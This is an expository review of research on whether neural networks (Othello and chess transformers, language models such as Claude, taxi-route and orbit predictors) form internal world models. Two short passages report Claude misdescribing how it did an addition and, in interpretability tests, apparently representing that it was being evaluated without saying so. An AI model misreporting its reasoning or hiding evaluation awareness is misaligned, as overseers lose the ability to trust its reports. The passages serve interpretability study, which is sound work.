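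A network trained to predict moves in 16 million human games seemed much more robust, failing in just under 40% of games that started with openings from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead started games with 30 random legal moves by each player, it failed in 86%. They suggest that it had looked reliable because its moves kept leading to familiar positions. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. The rules of chess stay the same after that point, so this is the kind of failure that Mitchell's 10 × 10 board was meant to expose.

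*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a similar weakness that Keyon Vafa and colleagues had found in a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings lead to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. There were only about 140,000 championship games, and they cover a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict them fairly well without learning rules that hold elsewhere.

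The chess attack is a strict test that people might also fail. Someone playing without seeing the board would probably make some illegal moves, especially in strange positions, and few would conclude that they had no model of chess. One illegal move in a game designed to cause it is therefore weak evidence that a network has no model. Failures rise sharply when the openings become unfamiliar, which is better evidence that the network's model depends on the kinds of games it has seen.

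Balogh and Jelasity also question whether their networks use the boards that probes find. They found that choosing White's moves to confuse the probe was a poor way to make the network play illegal moves. When the network did play an illegal move under this attack, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the network contained the information needed to reject it. In the networks trained on the largest sets of games, fewer than one in five of these moves were legal on the probe's board.

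This chess result seems to conflict with the results from Othello, but Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while the interventions on Othello-GPT started in earlier layers. A network could use a representation of the board in the middle of its computation and no longer need it at the end. The chess result shows that the board representation in the last layer has little influence on the move, but leaves open whether an earlier one does.

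### Which of the six criteria do they meet?

The best evidence concerns the original Othello-GPT, trained on random games.

| Criterion | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks states | Yes | Linear probes read 99.5% of the squares correctly |
| Captures changes | Mostly | It represents which discs a move has flipped, but works this out by local rules |
| Answers "what if" questions | Partly | Its predictions fit an altered board, but researchers have to alter it |
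| Gets used | Yes, alongside shortcuts | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Carries over | Partly | It copes with impossible boards, but has no way to handle a larger one |
| Gets revised | No | Its weights are fixed after training |

Nanda and colleagues used another probe to detect the discs that the last move flipped. When they removed this signal for one of the flipped discs, the network's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses information about the change as well as about the resulting position.

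The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often has the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board is correct. As the game goes on, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may sometimes be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it combines a shortcut with its model of the board. The network also follows the rules less reliably late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58, although its top choice is almost always legal.

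The evidence that Othello-GPT generalizes is stronger for its later layers than for its earlier ones. Given a board that no legal game could produce, the later layers still find the right moves, much as a chess player can play on from an odd arrangement of pieces. The earlier layers, which turn a list of moves into a board, depend much more on rules for particular squares. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can tell from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Othello-GPT therefore contains information that would help it judge someone else's game, but it was never trained to do this and has no output for reporting its judgment.

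None of these experiments shows a network revising its model. The closest is *MetaOthello*, in which a network trained on two sets of rules has to infer which set the current game follows. Chawla and colleagues found the part of the network that represents this choice and could switch it from one game to the other. But the network had already learned both sets of rules, whereas the children who saw a machine that needed two blickets had to learn a new rule from a few examples.

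## Do language models hold models of the world that their text describes?

Othello-GPT learned from complete records of a world with 64 squares and a few fixed rules. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4 and Claude learn from text about almost everything, much of it vague, outdated or false, so researchers rarely have a right answer to check a network's activations against. They also disagree about whether a network could learn a model of the world from text.

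### Can text teach a model of the world?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) connect this argument with an older puzzle about someone who tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone. Every definition leads only to more words, not to the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, since it learns which words go together but never meets a dog or climbs a staircase.

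In a 2022 essay, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun added that language captures only a small part of what people know. On this view, text records some of what people have worked out with their mental models, but not the models themselves. Gopnik similarly calls language models a cultural technology, like a library.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *LLMs are not like you and me* that language models never form proper world models. He thinks a world model should be something like a database, with a lasting record of each thing, which the system can consult and update. As evidence, he gives mistakes made by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. When he asked it for an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers, the list showed one of them dying before he was born. When a reader asked it for British prime ministers with an R in their names, it left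 out Churchill, Blair and Starmer.

These examples are weaker than they look. The first involved generating a picture, which may go wrong even if the network has the right dates. The second tests spelling as much as history, because the network receives names as tokens rather than letters. But Marcus is right that a system would have caught the first error if it could check its answers against a model of how lives and terms of office work.

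Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known argument that language models do model the world behind their text. He says that to predict text really well, a network has to work out what produced it. He gives the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. To predict the name, a network would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

The two sides rely on premises of different kinds:

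| Premise | Side | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives a language model no contact with the world | Against | Empirical, once people agree on what counts as contact |
| A system cannot represent things without such contact | Against | Philosophical |
| Text leaves out most of what people know | Against | Empirical |
| Language models make errors that a world model would prevent | Against | Empirical |
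| Perfect prediction requires recovering what produced the text | For | Logical, and true only with a limit on memory |
| Real networks predict too well to be relying on shortcuts | For | Empirical |

Philosophers dispute whether representing something requires contact with it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory that a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers links its present use to the original naming, so people who know almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him. Language models may inherit such links from the people who wrote their training text, although some philosophers object that a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do.

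For a world model, this matters less than whether text preserves enough of the world's structure. A mapmaker who never leaves home can draw an accurate coastline from sailors' reports if the reports are detailed enough. After training a language model on text, developers also adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers, and Millière and Mollo have argued that this favours internal states that help make the answers true.

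Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because a system could predict text perfectly without modelling anything if it had a vast list of texts to look up, like the stored list of tic-tac-toe games. No network could hold such a list, so it has to compress what it learns, but it might compress it into heuristics. Critics can't settle the question just by pointing out that the network was trained only to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training goal for a full account of what the system does. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out what training has produced.

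### Maps and timelines

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published an early and widely cited result of this kind. They gave the language model Llama 2 the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's location from the model's activations at the last token of the name. They also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. The probes did well on names that were not in the probes' training data, which suggested that the network had something like a map and a timeline.

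Later work found simpler explanations for part of this success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the spelling of a place's name alone predicts its location. Spelling helps because a name like Novosibirsk looks Russian even to someone who has never heard of the city. The probes are scored by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' raw scores, both for places worldwide and for places in the United States.

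The activations still contain a good deal of geography that is not in the names. The probes recovered between 63% and 77% of what spelling left unexplained. If spelling alone scored 0.50 and the probe scored 0.85, for example, the probe would have recovered 0.35 of the remaining 0.50, or 70%. For places within New York City, however, the probe scored only about 0.22 on Llama 2's smaller version, and the probes did barely better than chance on boroughs left out of their training, so there is no good evidence that the network had a map of the city.

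*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that a high score is compatible with very coarse knowledge. Someone who knows only that Lyon and Marseille are in France can place both quite accurately on a world map but can't say which is farther south. Similarly, a predictor given only the group to which each item belonged reached an *R*² of 0.96 to 1.00. The language models did beat a baseline built from word associations, but their advantage was smallest in ordering items within a group and in placing a country relative to a distant one, which are among the things people use maps and timelines for.

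*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation of how such maps arise. How often two months appear together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year, and a network that learns these frequencies will arrange the months in a circle. By similar reasoning, historical dates form a curve and places form a curved sheet. The mathematical proof covers word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based on its neighbours in text, but larger language models show the same shapes.

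This supports part of the case for learning from text, because it shows that patterns of words can preserve the layout of the world. But it also supports Li and colleagues' warning that such a map is weak evidence that the network inferred anything.

### Who has what in a story

A network can't learn from word counts where things are in a new story. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) made up descriptions of objects in various positions and trained probes to recover the layout from the network's activations. They also altered the activations to test whether the network used this information, and concluded that it represented the space described.

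A reader also has to keep track of who has what as a story changes. If Ann has the pie and Ben has the jam, a network that represented only two people and two foods could not identify who has the jam. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues found that linear probes could read the changing states of things in a text from a network's activations, and that altering those activations changed the text the network then generated. Feng and Steinhardt later found that networks use what they called binding IDs. In this story, the network would in effect add one tag to its activations for Ann and the pie, and another to those for Ben and the jam, so that it can match each person with the right food later.

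*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how networks use such bindings to work out what a character in a story believes. When the network is asked a question, a few attention heads look back at where the character appeared and retrieve what goes with that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) shows that networks combine position with other cues, such as the word that goes with the answer, because position becomes less reliable as the number of pairs grows. Researchers tested this by swapping activations between two versions of a text and checking which answer the network then gave.

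This way of tracking a story differs from the lasting record that Marcus wants. A transformer has the whole text available whenever it predicts a word, so it can look up who has the jam when someone asks, instead of updating a list after each sentence. A person listening to the story can't look back at the text. The network still passes a test of tracking states, but that doesn't show that it simulates the events in order, as someone imagining the scene might.

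*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) tested how accurately people and networks track entities in natural stories. Sufficiently large networks were more accurate than people, and both got worse as the situations became more complicated. Earlier studies had found robust tracking only in large networks trained on a lot of computer code, perhaps because those studies used artificially hard tests. Training to follow instructions improved the networks' answers to direct questions about the story, but not their performance on indirect tests. The ability therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, which fits Sutskever's argument.

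### Tracing a thought through the network

Probes show what information is present at one point in a network, but not how the network got from one piece of information to the next. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Many of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million "features" that mostly respond to one recognisable thing each. For a given prompt, they graphed which features had activated which others, then tested the graph by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

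In their simplest example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the network supplied that step itself and used it to reach the answer. It also had a shortcut alongside the two-step route. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding is not unique to Claude.

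The Dallas result is good evidence that a language model can combine two facts without writing down the step between them. But combining them is more like reading two entries from a map than running a simulation, since nothing in the example changes over time.

Another experiment showed Claude planning a rhyme before writing the line. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

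The poems show that a network trained to predict the next word can take later words into account. They are less relevant to whether Claude has a model of the world, because Claude is anticipating its own text rather than how a rabbit would behave.

Addition is a better test, since it follows exact rules. When Claude was asked for 36 + 59, some of its features estimated the answer at about 92, while others used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the method it had used. A language model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of the internal model behind its answer, though people are no more reliable when they rate their own understanding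 of zippers.

This method resembles a bag of heuristics, because it combines two incomplete calculations to get the right result. But the parts are general, and Claude uses at least one of them in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active while Claude read a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the year Claude predicted changed to 1998.

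Some features are also shared across languages. Many of the same features were active when Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. This suggests that the features represent size and temperature themselves, and that the network has learned more than which words tend to follow which.

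### Pulley problems

None of these examples requires a network to work out how a machine behaves. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested whether language models can do this with pulley systems, which Hegarty had used to study how people run mental models. They asked about mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but has to pull twice as much rope.

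The language models received each diagram only as computer code for drawing it. In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 systems, five times each. The true values ranged from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff varied details that don't affect mechanical advantage, such as the height of the ceiling and the thickness of the rope, and added parts unconnected to the system. Some systems also had extra pulleys that changed only the direction of the rope, which let the researchers distinguish a model that worked out the mechanical advantage from one that just counted pulleys.

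The task in the second and third studies was to say which system in each of 30 pairs had the greater advantage, or needed less force. One system in each pair worked. In the second study, the other system had the same parts placed at random. In the third, the other system looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight.

| Model | Exact answers | Effect of true advantage | Effect of number of pulleys | Working system or jumble? | Working system or connected dud? |
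|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | −0.040 | 0.398 | 80.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1% | −0.049 | 0.203 | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 0.035 | 0.168 | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 0.135 | 0.464 | 71.3% | 55.3% |

Guessing would be right about 20% of the time in the first study and 50% in the others, so the models were only slightly better than chance at giving the exact answer. Their estimates did tend to rise with the true value, and the two columns of effects show which features account for this. Each effect is the number of standard deviations by which a model's estimate changes when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Every model gave higher estimates for systems with more pulleys. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and the other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose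 reliably with the true mechanical advantage.

Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut, since systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. The models also left stray parts out of their count, so they could distinguish to some extent which parts belonged to the machine. But the third study makes it doubtful that they traced the rope's path. The two models tested averaged 50.8%, close to chance. GPT-4o's 55.3% looks slightly better, but when the researchers swapped left and right, it did not tend to get the same pairs right again. Its success on the jumbled systems may therefore have come from detecting the disorder.

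The study had no human participants, and many people would struggle to reason about a machine from drawing code. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The method of comparing results with a plausible shortcut will stay useful for longer. A single score in the first study, or the 80.7% average in the second, could have been mistaken for evidence of a mental model, and only that comparison showed how little of a mental model these models needed.

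### Why interpretability has not settled the matter

Researchers are very far from being able to read a network's whole method from its weights, so they have to infer it from evidence such as wrong answers about pulleys. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from those successes. Even in the successful cases, their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the network does.

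Even networks much smaller than language models are hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in Llama 3.1 8B. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed.

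Interpretability methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis appeared to find activity related to social emotions. Similarly, several common interpretability methods, including probes and some causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A claim to have found a world model therefore needs a comparison with such a network, like the one Li and colleagues made for Othello-GPT.

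Leading research groups have responded by changing their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely. A full account had proved difficult, while translating activations into ordinary text was working better. The team also changed its aims because it wanted results that would help with safety within 18 months.

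One translation method uses two copies of the language model under study. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the first copy to describe a set of activations in words and the second to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked these cases by other methods.

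Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They found a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on and use in reasoning without writing anything down. Methods like theirs make it easier to see what a network represents at a given moment. They don't show how the network computes one state from another, which is the evidence most needed to test for a world model.

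In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether the mechanisms are so hard to understand. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons, even in very large networks. Even if he is right, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have to work out what billions of connections do together.

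A language model may also have no single model of the world. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors reason well, others count how often a name comes up, and none grasps the whole case. Claude's two routes to "Austin" and its way of adding both fit this comparison. On this account, good answers need not come from one coherent model, and a language model may answer poorly even when it contains a sound procedure, because other mechanisms had more influence on the answer. An error about prime ministers or pulleys then shows only that no good model controlled that answer, which is a weaker conclusion than Marcus's.

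Othello-GPT gives another reason for caution, because researchers found its representation of the board with linear probes only after changing the labels. They knew exactly what an Othello board should contain, but researchers don't have that knowledge for most of what people write about.

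## Does accurate prediction bring the laws behind what is predicted?

Taxi routes, like board games, allow exact checks, because a street map shows whether a route is possible. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route began with codes for the starting point and the destination, followed by a compass direction for each street. The transformers learned to predict the next direction without being given the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

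One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, another from nearly shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and a third from random walks. All three did extremely well on the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost every time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

But counting legal moves is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the discs.

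### Two tests for a map

Their own tests look further ahead than one move. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach. A driver can continue in the same ways after either route, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. It accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The score is roughly the share of route pairs for which the network accepts the same continuations.

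In the distinction test, the two routes lead to different situations. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that some continuation, perhaps many moves long, is possible in one situation and impossible in the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network gets right.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how the network handled detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with another legal turn picked at random. They then checked whether the finished route was valid.

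| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Accuracy fell by about that much for the networks trained on efficient routes. The network trained on random walks lost little accuracy until detours became very frequent, presumably because its training routes went all over the city.

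Even that network seemed to have a bizarre map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, using an algorithm that added false streets only when a route didn't fit the real ones. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

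Language models did no better on a similar test that used seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where, but scored only 21% on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

### A good map and a lost position

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations for each intersection to get a characteristic pattern, then used these patterns to work out where the taxi was on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

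The researchers also replaced the network's pattern for the taxi's position, when the taxi was one move from its destination, with the pattern for another intersection from which a different move would reach the same destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the move that suited the new position in more than half of the trials. To test whether the network represents streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, fed in a move and observed which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. The network therefore tracks states, represents how moves change them, and uses these representations.

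Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's errors to overlap between the patterns it uses to represent intersections. It packs more than 4,500 patterns into a small part of its activations, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can replace it. This happens mostly when a route is already long and the destination is still far off. Training routes typically started nine moves from the destination, while the median for the routes used to reconstruct the map was 32. The compression test seems to detect the same weakness. The activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test.

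This is strong evidence that the tangled map misrepresents what the random-walk network had learned, and that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. But strengthening the correct position after every move raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours only from 63% to 72%, so something else must also be going wrong.

Vafa's conclusion holds up much better for the other two networks. The same method reliably located only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes, although both networks represented the direction of the destination. These percentages count quiet and busy intersections equally, which may partly explain why an earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues found the current intersection in over 90% of cases. A network can thus find the shortest route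 across Manhattan 97% of the time while representing the direction of the destination and having only patchy knowledge of the streets.

### The inductive bias probe

Both studies examined networks doing the tasks they had been trained for. A person who knows a city can also use that knowledge for something new, such as guessing from a few examples which addresses have high rents. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test around this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

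A few examples fit countless patterns, so any learner has to favour some patterns over others, a preference called its inductive bias. If a network has learned that a list of moves matters only because of the position it leads to, it should favour patterns in which the answers to a new task also depend on that position.

The simplest case is a walk along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes it as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay". Suppose that there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1. Take three lists of calls:

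- A: right, right, left (the frog ends on pad 2)
- B: stay, stay, right (pad 2)
- C: right, stay, right (pad 3)

The researchers first train a network to predict the next call. They then invent a task by tossing a coin to label each pad 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 lists of calls, each paired with the label of the pad it leads to. They record the network's answers for other lists, then repeat the procedure from the original network with new coin tosses, 100 times in all. They look at which lists get the same answer rather than whether each answer is correct, because a small set of examples may not determine every label.

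Let *x* and *x′* be two lists, φ(*x*) the state that *x* leads to, and *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) the answer for *x* after fine-tuning on the small dataset *D*. Let **1**(*y*, *y′*) equal 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ, and let E stand for the average over datasets and pairs of lists. The two scores are:

- respecting state: R-IB = E[**1**(*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*), *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x′*)) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*)]
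- distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − E[**1**(*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*), *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x′*)) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*)]

R-IB is how often lists that lead to the same state get the same answer. D-IB is how often lists that lead to different states get different answers. Suppose a network gave these answers after four rounds:

| Round | A (pad 2) | B (pad 2) | C (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
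| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B match in three rounds out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. The pairs from different pads, A with C and B with C, match in five comparisons out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. Both scores are needed because a network that gave the same answer to everything would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Two coins match half the time, so even a network that had learned the pads perfectly would average only 0.5 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

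On the line with five pads, every type of network tested made legal predictions 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The scores were much better with two or three pads.

### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A copy fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. This is surprising given the evidence that such networks represent the board internally and use that representation.

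Another of their experiments gives a more favorable result. They fine-tuned the networks to predict whether a position had more black discs or more white ones. The transformer trained on Othello moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained copy, and it also did better on two other questions about the board. So training on moves did give it something it could reuse. Because the untrained copy did worse on these tasks despite scoring better on the probe, the Othello probe scores are hard to interpret on their own.

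Vafa and colleagues then examined what the networks relied on, if not the whole board. Predicting the next move requires only enough of the board to know which moves are legal, and many different boards allow the same moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the entire board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They also split the score for distinguishing states by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. The line shows the same tendency, since pads 2, 3 and 4 all allow every call, and telling them apart does little to help a network that only predicts legal calls.

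A network can form groups of this kind and still have a proper map. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same exits also have similar patterns, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all the intersections apart by their patterns. They found that the grouping helps, because a network that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

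### Five laws of gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs cannonballs and tides:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's laws and Newton's law give nearly the same position for Mars next month, but only Newton's law helps with problems that aren't about orbits.

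Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of the planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the forces poorly.

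Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies. The search returned a different formula each time, and none was close to Newton's. For the second galaxy, the force depended on only one mass, as cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and for the fifth, on only the other, as cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))). As a check, they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

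All five samples came from one set of fine-tuned predictions, and a search for a formula will return something different each time if the numbers follow no simple rule. The different results therefore don't mean that the network stores five laws of gravity. The check shows that the method can find Newton's law when the predictions follow it, so the experiment is good evidence that the forces the network predicted did not follow that law. It is weaker evidence about what the network had used to predict the orbits.

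### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford gave an explanation for the failure and a way to fix it. They began with how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. An untrained network has no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

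The network had learned this only roughly. A linear formula recovered the true coordinates from its codes for the bins with an *R*² of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted the codes for points on a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. A network that can't place the planet accurately can't work out the planet's distance from the Sun, which it would need to calculate the force.

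They studied the problem in a simpler case, a point swinging back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the shortfall in the spatial map followed this rule:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*<sup>1.33</sup> / *D*<sup>1.15</sup>

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cuts it by a little more than half. Finer bins can therefore make the map worse unless the amount of data grows faster than the number of bins.

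Coordinates can instead be fed in as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts a whole orbit, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. The predicted planet ends up in the sun or flies off into space. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every training set size they tried.

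But the network still didn't compute Newton's forces accurately. How accurately it computed them depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. The figures below are the *R*² of the best linear probes.

| Context length | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Better |
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Worse |

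Newton's mechanics explains why two positions can be enough. If *r*₀ is the planet's previous position, *r*₁ its present one and Δ*t* the short time between them, the next position is approximately

*r*₂ ≈ 2*r*₁ − *r*₀ − (Δ*t*)² *GM* *r*₁ / |*r*₁|³

where *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, and suppose that the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would go on to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), a point on the circle. A network that sees only these two positions has to compute something equivalent to the pull, because there is nothing else it could use to bend the path.

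A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. This method also predicts better over many steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it probably favors this method when a network could also learn others. In this case, better prediction went with a less accurate representation of the force.

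### Set-up, architecture and size

All of these networks were transformers, so the original failure doesn't show that transformers can't represent Newton's forces. Encoding, noise and context length made the difference. In the taxi study, the training routes made the difference, since the network trained on nearly shortest routes had the same design and size as the one trained on random walks, though it also saw fewer routes. The training objective can matter too. Beckmann and colleagues tested a taxi network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A probe identified the correct next intersection 95% of the time, compared with 82% for an otherwise similar network without the extra objective.

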